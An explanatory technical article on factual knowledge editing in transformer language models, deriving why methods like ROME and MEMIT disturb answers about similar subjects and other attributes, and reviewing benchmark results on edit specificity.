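# How editing one fact in a language model changes its answers about similar subjects and about the subject's other attributes

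## What is a factual edit, and what does it mean for one to spread?

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing one fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. A language model is a neural network that picks up many facts as it learns to predict how a text continues. Some of these are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct a single fact by altering a small share of the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Researchers also edit models to study where and how they store facts, since a change at a chosen spot that alters only the chosen fact is evidence about both.

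An edit meant to change one fact can also change the model's answers about others. For example, an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may also make it place the Louvre there, or change its answer about who designed the tower. These side effects depend on what the edit does to the network.

### Facts as triples

Model-editing researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). To test whether a model has the fact, they give it an unfinished sentence made from the subject and relation, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and check whether it continues with "Paris". An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, here to "Rome".

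In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME first looks for the layers that hold a fact and then rewrites their weights directly, an approach called locate-then-edit. Later work still uses it as a reference point. To test ROME, they built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements like "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They chose false statements because a model gives them a low probability before the edit, which makes the test harder than one where the model already somewhat favours the new answer.

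### How a transformer gets from subject to object

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which much of this research rests. Each layer $l$ makes two additions to a token's vector $h$, one from its attention component and one from its feed-forward component:

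$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds to it. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, uses the account of the stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

In these models, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model processes the token "Tower", it has read "The Eiffel" but not "is located in", so its computation at that point is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome?*, concludes from this that the middle layers retrieve many attributes of the tower at once, and that attention at the end of the prompt then selects the one the prompt is about.

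Meng, Bau and colleagues chose this token because of an experiment. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements it completed correctly and added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only the feed-forward outputs at that token, over runs of ten layers, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. ROME therefore changes a middle feed-forward layer and bases the edit on the last subject token. That token matters most on average but not in every case; for "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi".

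### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its length. The function then damps some entries and lets others through, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original length. With $x$ for the incoming vector and $\sigma$ for the function:

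$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,k$$

ROME treats $k$, the vector that enters the second matrix, as a key that identifies the subject. It treats $m$, the vector that comes out, as a value that contains the information the layer has stored about that subject.

Keys and values belong to an older idea, the linear associative memory. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, showed that a single matrix can store many pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and a value. To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key and adds the resulting grid of products to the matrix. To recall the value, one multiplies the matrix by the key.

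In a small example with two-number keys, a matrix stores a vector for Paris under the key (1, 0) and one for London under (0, 1). The Paris vector is the matrix's first column and the London vector is its second, so multiplying the matrix by (1, 0) returns the Paris vector exactly. Recall is perfect because the keys are at right angles. A key of (0.6, 0.8) would return a blend of the two vectors. Kohonen called the unwanted part of such a blend "crosstalk". Anderson, who was modelling groups of brain cells, called his version an interactive memory because the stored traces interact.

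A matrix whose keys have $N$ entries can hold at most $N$ keys at right angles to each other. It can hold more if recall is approximate, using the matrix with the smallest total squared error. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, applied this view to image generators and found how to overwrite one key–value pair while disturbing the others as little as possible. One such change made a generator put hats on horses, both in the image they had edited and in new ones. ROME applies their method to language models.

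The description of the second matrix as this sort of memory is a hypothesis about what training has produced, since nobody designed the matrix to be one. The main evidence for it is that edits derived from it work. The mathematics also assumes that training left the matrix at or near the least-squares optimum for the pairs it holds, which is hard to check.

The word "key" means something different in ROME than in an earlier paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). The earlier paper describes feed-forward layers neuron by neuron. Each key is a set of weights in the first matrix that responds to some pattern in the input, and it has its own value vector in the second matrix. In ROME, a key is the whole pattern of activity between the two matrices, so a fact involves many neurons, each of which takes part in many facts.

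### The three steps of ROME

Suppose the aim is to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

ROME first finds the key. It feeds the model texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and records the vector that enters the second matrix at the last token of the name, in layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. Attention lets the words before the name affect this vector, so ROME averages it over a few dozen short random openings that the model generates. The averaging helps somewhat, since the combined score for edit quality in Meng and colleagues' tests dropped from 89.2 to 86.1 without any openings. The key contains nothing about location, so an edit to the tower's height would start from the same key.

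The second step finds the value while the weights stay fixed. ROME treats the layer's output at the last subject token as a free vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, in at most 20 small updates, until the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the objective discourages changes in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model treats the tower as. Meng and colleagues call such a change "essence drift". No other term explicitly protects attributes such as the tower's height or architect.

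The third step writes the pair into the network. ROME changes the second matrix so that the key from step one returns exactly the value from step two. Of the matrices that would do this, it uses the one that least disturbs existing associations, again measured by squared error. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

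From then on every text the model processes runs through the altered matrix, including texts that have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. For each fact, MEMIT computes a target vector for the last subject token at the end of a run of middle layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). It then changes the second matrix of each layer in the run so that each layer supplies a roughly equal share of the difference between the current vector and the target. Within a layer, it fits all the new pairs together by least squares. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives both methods from one objective and points out that the least-squares fit is a looser constraint than ROME's exact match.

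### Wanted and unwanted change

An edit should change more than one sentence. Meng and colleagues' project page shows GPT-J's answers after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model gives directions from Berlin that treat the tower as being in Rome, and it lists places in Rome as nearby sights. They count this as success, since a model that could only repeat the edited sentence would not have learned the fact in any useful sense. However, such consequences are difficult to separate from damage.

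| Question to the edited model | Right answer | What a wrong answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | A failed edit |
| In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy | A missing consequence |
| In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Bleed-over across subjects |
| Who designed the Eiffel Tower? How tall is it? | Same as before the edit | Bleed-over across relations |

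Bleed-over across subjects is an unwanted change in a model's answers about a subject other than the edited one. The ROME paper, which spells it "bleedover", predicts that it mainly affects similar subjects, because they are close to the edited subject in the model's internal space. Its CounterFact benchmark therefore includes, for each edit, other subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées for an edit to the Eiffel Tower. An older benchmark, zsRE, checks a randomly chosen unrelated fact instead, and the paper reports that this check barely detects damage.

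*But is it really in Rome?* gives an informal example of the same thing. It edits GPT-2 so that cheese comes from something other than milk, then measures the probability of "milk" for other cheeses. The probability fell for every cheese compared, including cheddar, feta and gouda, though usually not enough to change the model's top answer. "Fromage", the French word for cheese, showed no effect. According to the post, the results vary with the wording of the prompt, so they illustrate the phenomenon but give little evidence of its size. They do suggest that subjects with similar meanings are not necessarily similar to the network.

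Bleed-over across relations is an unwanted change in the edited subject's other attributes. The ROME paper also gives examples of this, under the heading of essence drift. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model at one point described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call such drift "a nuanced form of bleedover that is hard to detect quantitatively". CounterFact's main measure of specificity (how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged) would not detect this drift because it covers only neighbouring subjects.

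Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish an edit's consequences from its damage more carefully in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, change or delete for its knowledge to fit the edited world. If Lionel Messi moves to a team in Miami, his league and country of residence should change too. Some edits have far larger ripple effects than others. Moving the city of Rome to France, for example, would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak around it. They also define a relation specificity test, which detects bleed-over across relations by checking whether attributes that do not depend on the edited one have stayed the same.

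Ripples and damage are not always easy to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues say that adding a sibling for the musician Prince should not change who his mother is, but the same paper describes a rule by which a new sibling's mother also becomes the subject's mother. Both positions are defensible, and a benchmark's choice between them determines whether a changed answer about the mother counts as a ripple or as damage. They also concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. The cases that matter most here are easier. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower gives no reason to change the Louvre's location or the tower's height.

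An edit can also spread too far and not far enough at the same time. The edited GPT-2 in *But is it really in Rome?* placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt named the tower, but a prompt that started from Rome and didn't name the tower still led to the Colosseum. The two faults are easy to confuse because papers use "ripple effect" differently. Cohen and colleagues use it for changes an edit should bring about, while *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it for unwanted side effects. "Bleed-over" always refers to damage.

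### Which models the evidence comes from

Editing a model's weights requires access to them, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly with between 0.3 and 20 billion parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues edited models from GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) up to GPT-J, and the MEMIT paper went as far as GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Cohen and colleagues covered much the same range. They also tested GPT-3 (175 billion), but they had no access to its weights, so they could only state the new fact in the prompt and see how the model reasoned from it. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing methods to moral judgements, still runs its main experiments on the small GPT-2 XL and tests only ROME on the larger Llama-2-7B.

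Results from small models may not hold for large ones. When Cohen and colleagues applied ROME to models of increasing size, average accuracy on their tests rose with the number of parameters. The tests cover both facts that should change after an edit and facts that should stay the same.

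## Why must changing one stored fact disturb others?

The second matrix of a feed-forward layer stores all its facts in the same weights. Every key is multiplied by those weights, so a change that alters the output for one key also alters it for any other key that points partly in the same direction. The mathematics behind ROME gives the exact size of this side effect.

### From an edit to its side effects

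Write $W$ for the second matrix before the edit, $k_*$ for the edited subject's key and $v_*$ for the value that makes the model give the new object. The columns of $K$ are the keys whose outputs should stay as they are. ROME looks for a new matrix $W'$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

Meng and colleagues use the stored values $V$ where $WK$ appears here, so their derivation must assume that $W$ is at the least-squares optimum. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* reaches the same solution without that assumption by requiring only that the current outputs change as little as possible.

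The solution uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising something under a constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{T}, \qquad C = KK^{T}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a column of unknown numbers, one for each entry of the output. The matrix $C$ records how strongly each entry of the keys occurs and which entries occur together. ROME estimates it from 100,000 keys taken from Wikipedia text, at every kind of token and not only at the names of subjects. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $C$ gives the new matrix, and the constraint then determines $\Lambda$:

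$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The numerator $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change in output that the edit makes for its own subject. To find what happens to another subject, multiply the new matrix by that subject's key $k$ and subtract the old output:

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k^{T}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction on the right is a single number, called the key overlap, which equals 1 for the edited key itself. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same fraction to explain why models deteriorate after many edits. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses it under another name to study how well an edit made in English carries over to other languages.

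The formula adds a multiple of the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, to the output for every disturbed key, and has no term for the direction in which a neighbour's own output ought to move. If that vector changes the model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, it also pushes the Louvre's location from Paris towards Rome. A negative overlap reverses the push. In either case, the push is added to the Louvre's old output and doesn't replace it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, similarly describe editing as adding a patch to old knowledge rather than replacing it.

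The change is proportional to the overlap, so a key with an overlap of 0.2 gets a fifth of the edited subject's change. The overlap can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a key that points the same way as $k_*$ but is twice as long has an overlap of 2.

The fraction does not include the new object. As Bau and colleagues pointed out for image generators, the update direction $C^{-1}k_*$ depends only on the edited key and the statistics of the other keys. Changing the tower's location to Tokyo would therefore disturb the same subjects, in the same proportions, as changing it to Rome, though the pushes would differ in direction and perhaps in size.

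### What whitening does

The only keys that escape are those with $k^{T}C^{-1}k_* = 0$. Without the $C^{-1}$ in the middle, this would be the ordinary condition for two vectors to be at right angles. The extra matrix rescales the space first. Hu and colleagues make this visible by splitting $C^{-1}$ into two equal factors and giving one to each key:

$$\tilde{k} = C^{-1/2}k, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\tilde{k}\cdot\tilde{k}_*}{\tilde{k}_*\cdot\tilde{k}_*}$$

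This rescaling, called whitening, shrinks the directions in which keys are usually large and stretches those in which they are usually small, until keys are equally large on average in every direction. Features that nearly all keys share then affect the comparison much less than rare ones. The edit leaves the output for another key unchanged only if that key is at right angles to the edited key after this rescaling.

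Whitening comes from the aim of disturbing other keys as little as possible. If the edit instead made the smallest possible change to the weights, the identity matrix would replace $C$ in the derivation, and the overlap would be the plain one, $k\cdot k_*/k_*\cdot k_*$. Ordinary training has a similar effect. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats a small training step on a new fact about one subject as a rank-one addition along that subject's plain key, so the plain overlap between two subjects' keys determines how much of the change carries over to a stored fact about the other.

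### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the effect. Let the first entry stand for something most subjects in the sample share, such as being a well-known name, and let the other two stand for rarer features. The numbers are invented:

$$k_* = (2,1,0), \qquad k = (2,0,1), \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}16&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $k_*$ belongs to the Eiffel Tower and $k$ to the Louvre. Multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves the overlap unchanged, so only the relative sizes of its entries matter. The 16 means that the first entry of a key is typically four times as large as the others.

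Without whitening, the dot product of the two keys is $2\times2 + 1\times0 + 0\times1 = 4$, and the dot product of the tower's key with itself is $4+1=5$, so the overlap is $4/5 = 0.8$. An edit that moves the tower to Rome would therefore also apply four fifths of the same change to the Louvre.

Whitening divides the first entry of each key by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The tower's key becomes $(0.5,1,0)$ and the Louvre's becomes $(0.5,0,1)$. The product of the two keys is now 0.25 and the product of the tower's key with itself is 1.25, so the overlap falls to 0.2. The whitened edit disturbs the Louvre only a quarter as much as the unwhitened one, although it changes the weights nearly twice as much. The length of its weight change is 0.81 times that of the intended output change, compared with 0.45 without whitening.

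The same calculation applies to keys whose outputs the edit should change. Suppose another name for the tower, such as "La Tour Eiffel", has the key $(2,0.3,0)$. This key has the common feature in full but only part of the feature that distinguishes the tower.

| Key | Whitened key | Overlap without whitening | Overlap with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (2, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
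| Louvre (2, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rephrased name (2, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Whitening improves the separation, since the rephrased name now gets over twice the Louvre's share instead of about the same. But it also cuts the name's share roughly in half, and what remains may be too little to change the answer. The formula depends only on where the keys lie, not on whether they name the edited subject.

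### Another relation of the same subject

For the tower's other attributes, the overlap is exactly 1. The model processes the last subject token before the relation, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" produce the same key, which makes the top and bottom of the fraction equal. The question about the architect therefore gets the whole change intended for the location.

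The overlap may differ slightly from 1, because ROME averages its key over random openings, while a real prompt has one particular opening or none. A prompt that puts the relation first, such as "The architect of the Eiffel Tower", can also shift the key. Whitening cannot separate identical keys, because it rescales both in the same way.

### Several edits at once

A batch of edits has several edited keys, which form the columns of a matrix $K_1$. The columns of another matrix, $R$, hold the intended changes in output. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues derive the update

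$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

The matrix $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{T}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight of typically about 15,000 that sets how much old associations count against new ones. Multiplying the update by any key $k$ gives

$$\Delta k = R\,a(k), \qquad a(k) = K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}k$$

With several edits, the single overlap becomes a list of numbers, $a(k)$, one for each edit. The disturbance is the sum of the intended changes, each multiplied by its number. A subject may therefore get a little of "Rome" from one edit and a little of "basketball" from another.

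With only one edit, this reduces to

$$a(k) = \frac{k^{T}C_0^{-1}k_*}{1 + k_*^{T}C_0^{-1}k_*}$$

This is ROME's overlap with an extra 1 in the denominator. Even the edited key gets less than its full change, because MEMIT gives up some accuracy on the new fact to reduce disturbance elsewhere. The exact batch version in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* uses $(K_1^{T}C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^{T}C^{-1}k$, which gives each edited key all of its own change and none of the others'.

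If the exact method edits the tower and the Louvre from the worked example together, the rephrased name gets 0.42 of the tower's change and 0.12 of the Louvre's. Calculating the two edits separately and adding them would make these shares 0.44 and 0.2. Worse, the tower's own key would get its full change plus a fifth of the Louvre's. The joint calculation avoids this by accounting for the overlap between the edited keys.

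Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, used MEMIT to write 700 facts into Llama-3.1-8B in each of 12 languages. When they calculated each language's update separately and added the updates together, average accuracy, which included questions unrelated to the edits, was zero in every language. When each calculation included the keys from all 12 languages, average accuracy in English was 66%.

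Joint calculation fails if two edits have the same key but need different values, because a matrix can return only one output for each input. The exact method then has no solution, and a least-squares fit aims for the average of the two values. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this with 100 made-up facts about one subject, "John Smith", and a matching set in which every fact had a different subject. With all 100 facts in one batch, MEMIT succeeded on 99% to 100% of the facts with different subjects in four models, but only 27% to 38% of those about John Smith. The success rate for John Smith began to drop with just two facts in a batch.

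To address this, they looked for one value that works for all the facts about a subject, which raised success on the John Smith facts to between 51% and 71%. So a single value can carry several attributes at once, as it must if the key doesn't depend on the relation.

### More facts than dimensions

Training can't arrange GPT-2 XL's keys so that edits never disturb each other's subjects. Every pair of whitened keys would have to be at right angles, and if keys have $N$ entries, at most $N$ of them can all be at right angles to each other. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, but its training text named far more than 6,400 subjects, so some of their keys must overlap. Storing more items than there are dimensions, with vectors that can't all be at right angles, is known as superposition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses superposition to argue that beyond a certain number of edits, no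 method can be both perfectly local and perfectly general.

A less ambitious plan is to protect only the existing keys, by confining edits to directions orthogonal to all of them. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, is based on this idea. But the existing keys span the whole space, so there are no such directions. ROME's formula depends on this, since $C$ has an inverse only if the keys in $K$ span the space. Any change to $W$ therefore alters the output for at least one existing key.

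AlphaEdit works around this by treating very weak directions as empty. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, found that the outputs for existing keys still changed over 2,000 successive AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B. The change grew with the number of edits and was often larger than under MEMIT, which does not search for empty directions.

Some disturbance is therefore unavoidable, but dimension counting alone doesn't make it large. If $C$ is the average of $kk^{T}$ over the existing keys, no matrix that satisfies ROME's constraint can bring their mean squared change in output below

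$$\frac{\lVert v_* - Wk_* \rVert^2}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

ROME reaches this minimum. The denominator is the squared length of the whitened edited key, which averages exactly $N$ over all existing keys. In GPT-2 XL, $N = 6400$, so editing a key of typical length causes a root-mean-square disturbance of $1/\sqrt{6400}$, or one eightieth, of the intended change. The disturbance is larger for a subject whose whitened key is unusually short, meaning it has few distinctive features.

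An average of an eightieth is unlikely to change many answers. But that average covers every kind of token, so the subjects most like the edited one can have much larger overlaps without noticeably raising the average. The size of those overlaps in real models depends on how training has arranged the keys, which this calculation does not determine.

Small disturbances can also add up. After a series of edits, the total change to a stored key's output is the sum of each edit's change multiplied by its overlap with that key. Hu and colleagues conclude that this interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, which is true if the shifts reinforce each other. If each shift were an eightieth of an intended change, 1,000 of them in the same direction would add up to 12.5 times an intended change. In random directions, they would mostly cancel and total about 0.4 times an intended change.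 Liu and colleagues' proof that interference grows relies partly on the assumption that successive edits do not work against each other.

### From the layer's output to the model's answer

The overlap formula is exact, but it describes only the output of one matrix for one key. The model produces its answer much later, at the end of the prompt, after attention has copied information from the subject and the remaining layers have processed it.

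Verma and colleagues treat everything after the edited layer as another matrix, $J$, which converts a push into changes in the scores of possible answers. This approximation works for small changes, but $J$ depends on the prompt. The questions about the Eiffel Tower's location and its architect get the same push, yet it may change the scores for one question and not the other. An overlap of 1 therefore means that the architect question gets the full push, but its answer may or may not change.

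Even when later layers respond, the answer changes only if the push is large enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose the model scores Paris 5 points above Rome as the Louvre's location, and the full push would shift the comparison by 10 points towards Rome. With an overlap of 0.2, the shift is 2 points and Paris still leads by 3. An overlap of 0.8 shifts it by 8 points, which puts Rome ahead. For the cheeses in *But is it really in Rome?*, the original answer usually kept a reduced lead, as in the first case. When two neighbours have equal overlap, one answer can still change while the other doesn't, if the model's original answer had a larger lead for one than for the other.

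Verma and colleagues' results suggest that this later processing matters a great deal. They compared ROME edits made in English with edits made directly in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. For each fact, they measured how far the English edit's output at the edited layer was from the direct edit's, and how much less the English edit helped the right answer. The two measures were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations from 0.11 to 0.22.

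They also retrained Llama-3.1-8B to bring the keys of different languages closer together. The average overlap between English and German keys rose from 0.21 to 0.86, but the share of German prompts on which the edit worked fell from 73% to 61%. For Hindi, the overlap rose from 0.03 to 0.62 and the success rate hardly changed, while the success rates for Urdu and Chinese improved. The retraining also lowered the model's accuracy on a general language test by 4 to 8 points, so overlap was not the only thing that changed. Still, making an English edit act more strongly on German prompts is of limited use if it shifts the model's output in the wrong direction, and Verma and colleagues found that most of the change needed for German was at right angles to the change made by the English edit.

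When an edit spans several layers, changing one layer alters the input to the next, which changes the keys there. MEMIT therefore recalculates the edited subjects' keys after each layer. Other subjects' keys also shift, so the total disturbance to those subjects depends on overlaps that change as the edit proceeds. For simplicity, Yan and colleagues assume that the edited layer affects the answer through a single attention layer. They argue that this is the most direct route, but acknowledge that real models have many others.

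## How often do edits change answers about similar subjects?

Most measurements of how edits change answers about similar subjects come from CounterFact, the ROME paper's benchmark. A single ROME edit reverses few answers about neighbouring subjects on this benchmark, but CounterFact measures only one kind of change and may leave out the subjects that an edit affects most.

### How CounterFact counts changed answers

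Each record in CounterFact pairs its false statement with two rephrased prompts about the same fact and ten "neighbourhood prompts" about other subjects. Meng and colleagues found these subjects by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for entries with the same relation and original object.

After the edit, the test compares the probabilities of two answers for each neighbour: the original object $o^c$ (Paris) and the edit's new object $o^*$ (Rome). The Neighborhood Score is the share of prompts on which the original object is still more probable:

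$$P'(o^c) > P'(o^*)$$

The Neighborhood Magnitude is the average of $P'(o^c) - P'(o^*)$, where $P'$ is a probability in the edited model. If the edited model gives Paris 30% and Rome 10% as the Louvre's city, the prompt counts as a success and contributes 20 percentage points to the average.

These measures suit the kind of damage that key overlap predicts, a push towards the new object.

### The results of 2022

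Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. They compared ROME with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact, and with a constrained version of fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. They also tested MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight change. In the table, efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the original one for the edited subject. All figures are percentages except the magnitude, which is in percentage points.

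| Model and method | Efficacy | Same, rephrased prompts | Neighborhood Score | Neighborhood Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | −6.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 3.5 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | −11.6 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 7.3 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 5.2 |
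| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | −50.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 6.8 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | −6.0 |

GPT-2 XL preferred the false object on 21.9% of the prompts before any edit, so ROME's score of 75.4 doesn't mean that it damaged a quarter of the neighbours. ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points, so it reversed at least one in 29 of the comparisons that the model had previously got right. On GPT-J, the score fell by 4.1 points, so ROME reversed at least one in 20. The true proportions could be higher, because any comparison that changed from wrong to right would offset one that changed from right to wrong.

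The Neighborhood Magnitude shows more of the disturbance. ROME reduced the original object's average lead over the new object by 16% on GPT-2 XL and by 29% on GPT-J. Small overlaps between the subjects' keys would have this effect.

Fine-tuning affected similar subjects far more. On GPT-J, the original object remained more probable than the new one on only 10.3% of the prompts about them, and the new object's probability was higher by 50.7 points on average. Constrained fine-tuning affected these subjects much less, but it made the new object more probable on fewer than half of the rephrased prompts. MEND shows the same trade-off. When Meng and colleagues trained it on CounterFact's own edits, its success on rephrased prompts in GPT-2 XL rose from 65.4% to 97.0%, but its Neighborhood Score fell from 37.9 to 5.5. ROME was the only method they tested that did well on both rephrased prompts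 and prompts about similar subjects.

In an example of generated text, they also edited GPT-2 XL so that the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work became medicine, then asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The unedited model had described Millikan as an astronomer. After the same edit with MEND, the model wrote that his area of work was medicine and his expertise was the immune system. After fine-tuning, it wrote that he studied "the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". After ROME, it still placed him in astronomy and astrophysics. That answer is wrong, but it counts as a success for specificity, which only requires that the edit leave the model's description of Millikan unchanged.

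### A failed edit looks specific

More recent work tests newer models and makes thousands of edits at a time. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's own method, ORE, adjusts the model's internal vectors, not its weights. Two of the other methods, RECT and PRUNE, limit how much edits change the weights. The table gives results, in percent, for seven of the methods after 5,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B. Generality is success on rephrased prompts.

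| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 8.32 | 10.47 | 88.25 |
| RECT | 67.18 | 45.69 | 88.91 |
| MEMIT | 96.40 | 76.77 | 86.57 |
| AlphaEdit | 94.07 | 75.15 | 84.69 |
| ORE | 97.78 | 96.81 | 76.63 |
| PRUNE | 95.29 | 87.75 | 67.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.95 | 91.94 | 38.73 |

ROME has the second-highest specificity in the table and by far the lowest efficacy. The model kept its answers about neighbouring subjects, but it also kept its answers about most of the subjects ROME was supposed to edit. An unedited model would show the same pattern. In the 2022 results, for example, unedited GPT-J had an efficacy of 16.3 and a Neighborhood Score of 83.0. Specificity therefore means little unless it is read alongside efficacy. ROME's failure over thousands of edits doesn't show how a single ROME edit would affect this model.

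The comparison omits an unedited LLaMA-3-8B, so it is hard to tell how much damage each score represents. ROME's row can serve as a rough substitute if its failed edits left the model nearly unchanged. On that assumption, 5,000 MEMIT edits lowered the neighbours' score by about 2 points, ORE's by 12, PRUNE's by 21 and fine-tuning's by 50. These figures may not be directly comparable with those of 2022, because Yu and colleagues give a stricter formula for specificity, which requires the original object to be the model's most probable answer, not just more probable than the new one.

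More edits don't always lower specificity. AlphaEdit's specificity on LLaMA-3-8B was 67.28 after 2,000 edits and 84.69 after 5,000. Over the same range its generality fell from 92.90 to 75.15, so specificity may have risen because each edit affected fewer other prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit had a generality of 95.80 and a specificity of 82.88 after 2,000 edits, so the trade-off between the two is steeper in some models than in others.

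### What a comparison of two answers misses

The Neighborhood Score looks at the probabilities of two objects and ignores every other answer. In this invented example, an edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the test asks for the Louvre's city:

| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 60% | 20% |
| Rome | 2% | 15% |
| Milan | 1% | 40% |
| All others | 37% | 25% |

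The model's top answer has changed from Paris to Milan, but the Neighborhood Score counts the prompt as a success because Paris is still more probable than Rome.

To detect such changes, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, proposed a measure called Neighborhood KL. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and applies it to the model's predictions for the next token before and after the edit:

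$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

The sum is over every token $w$ in the model's vocabulary, where $P$ refers to the unedited model and $P'$ to the edited one. It is zero if the predictions are unchanged and grows as they become more different. For the Louvre example, it is about 0.73 if we count "all others" as a single token.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues applied both measures to single edits. On GPT-2 XL, the Neighborhood Scores were nearly the same, at 78% for the unedited model, 77% for MEMIT and 76% for ROME, but ROME's divergence was about five times MEMIT's. On GPT-J, the scores were 82% for MEMIT and 79% for ROME, and ROME's divergence was nearly four times MEMIT's.

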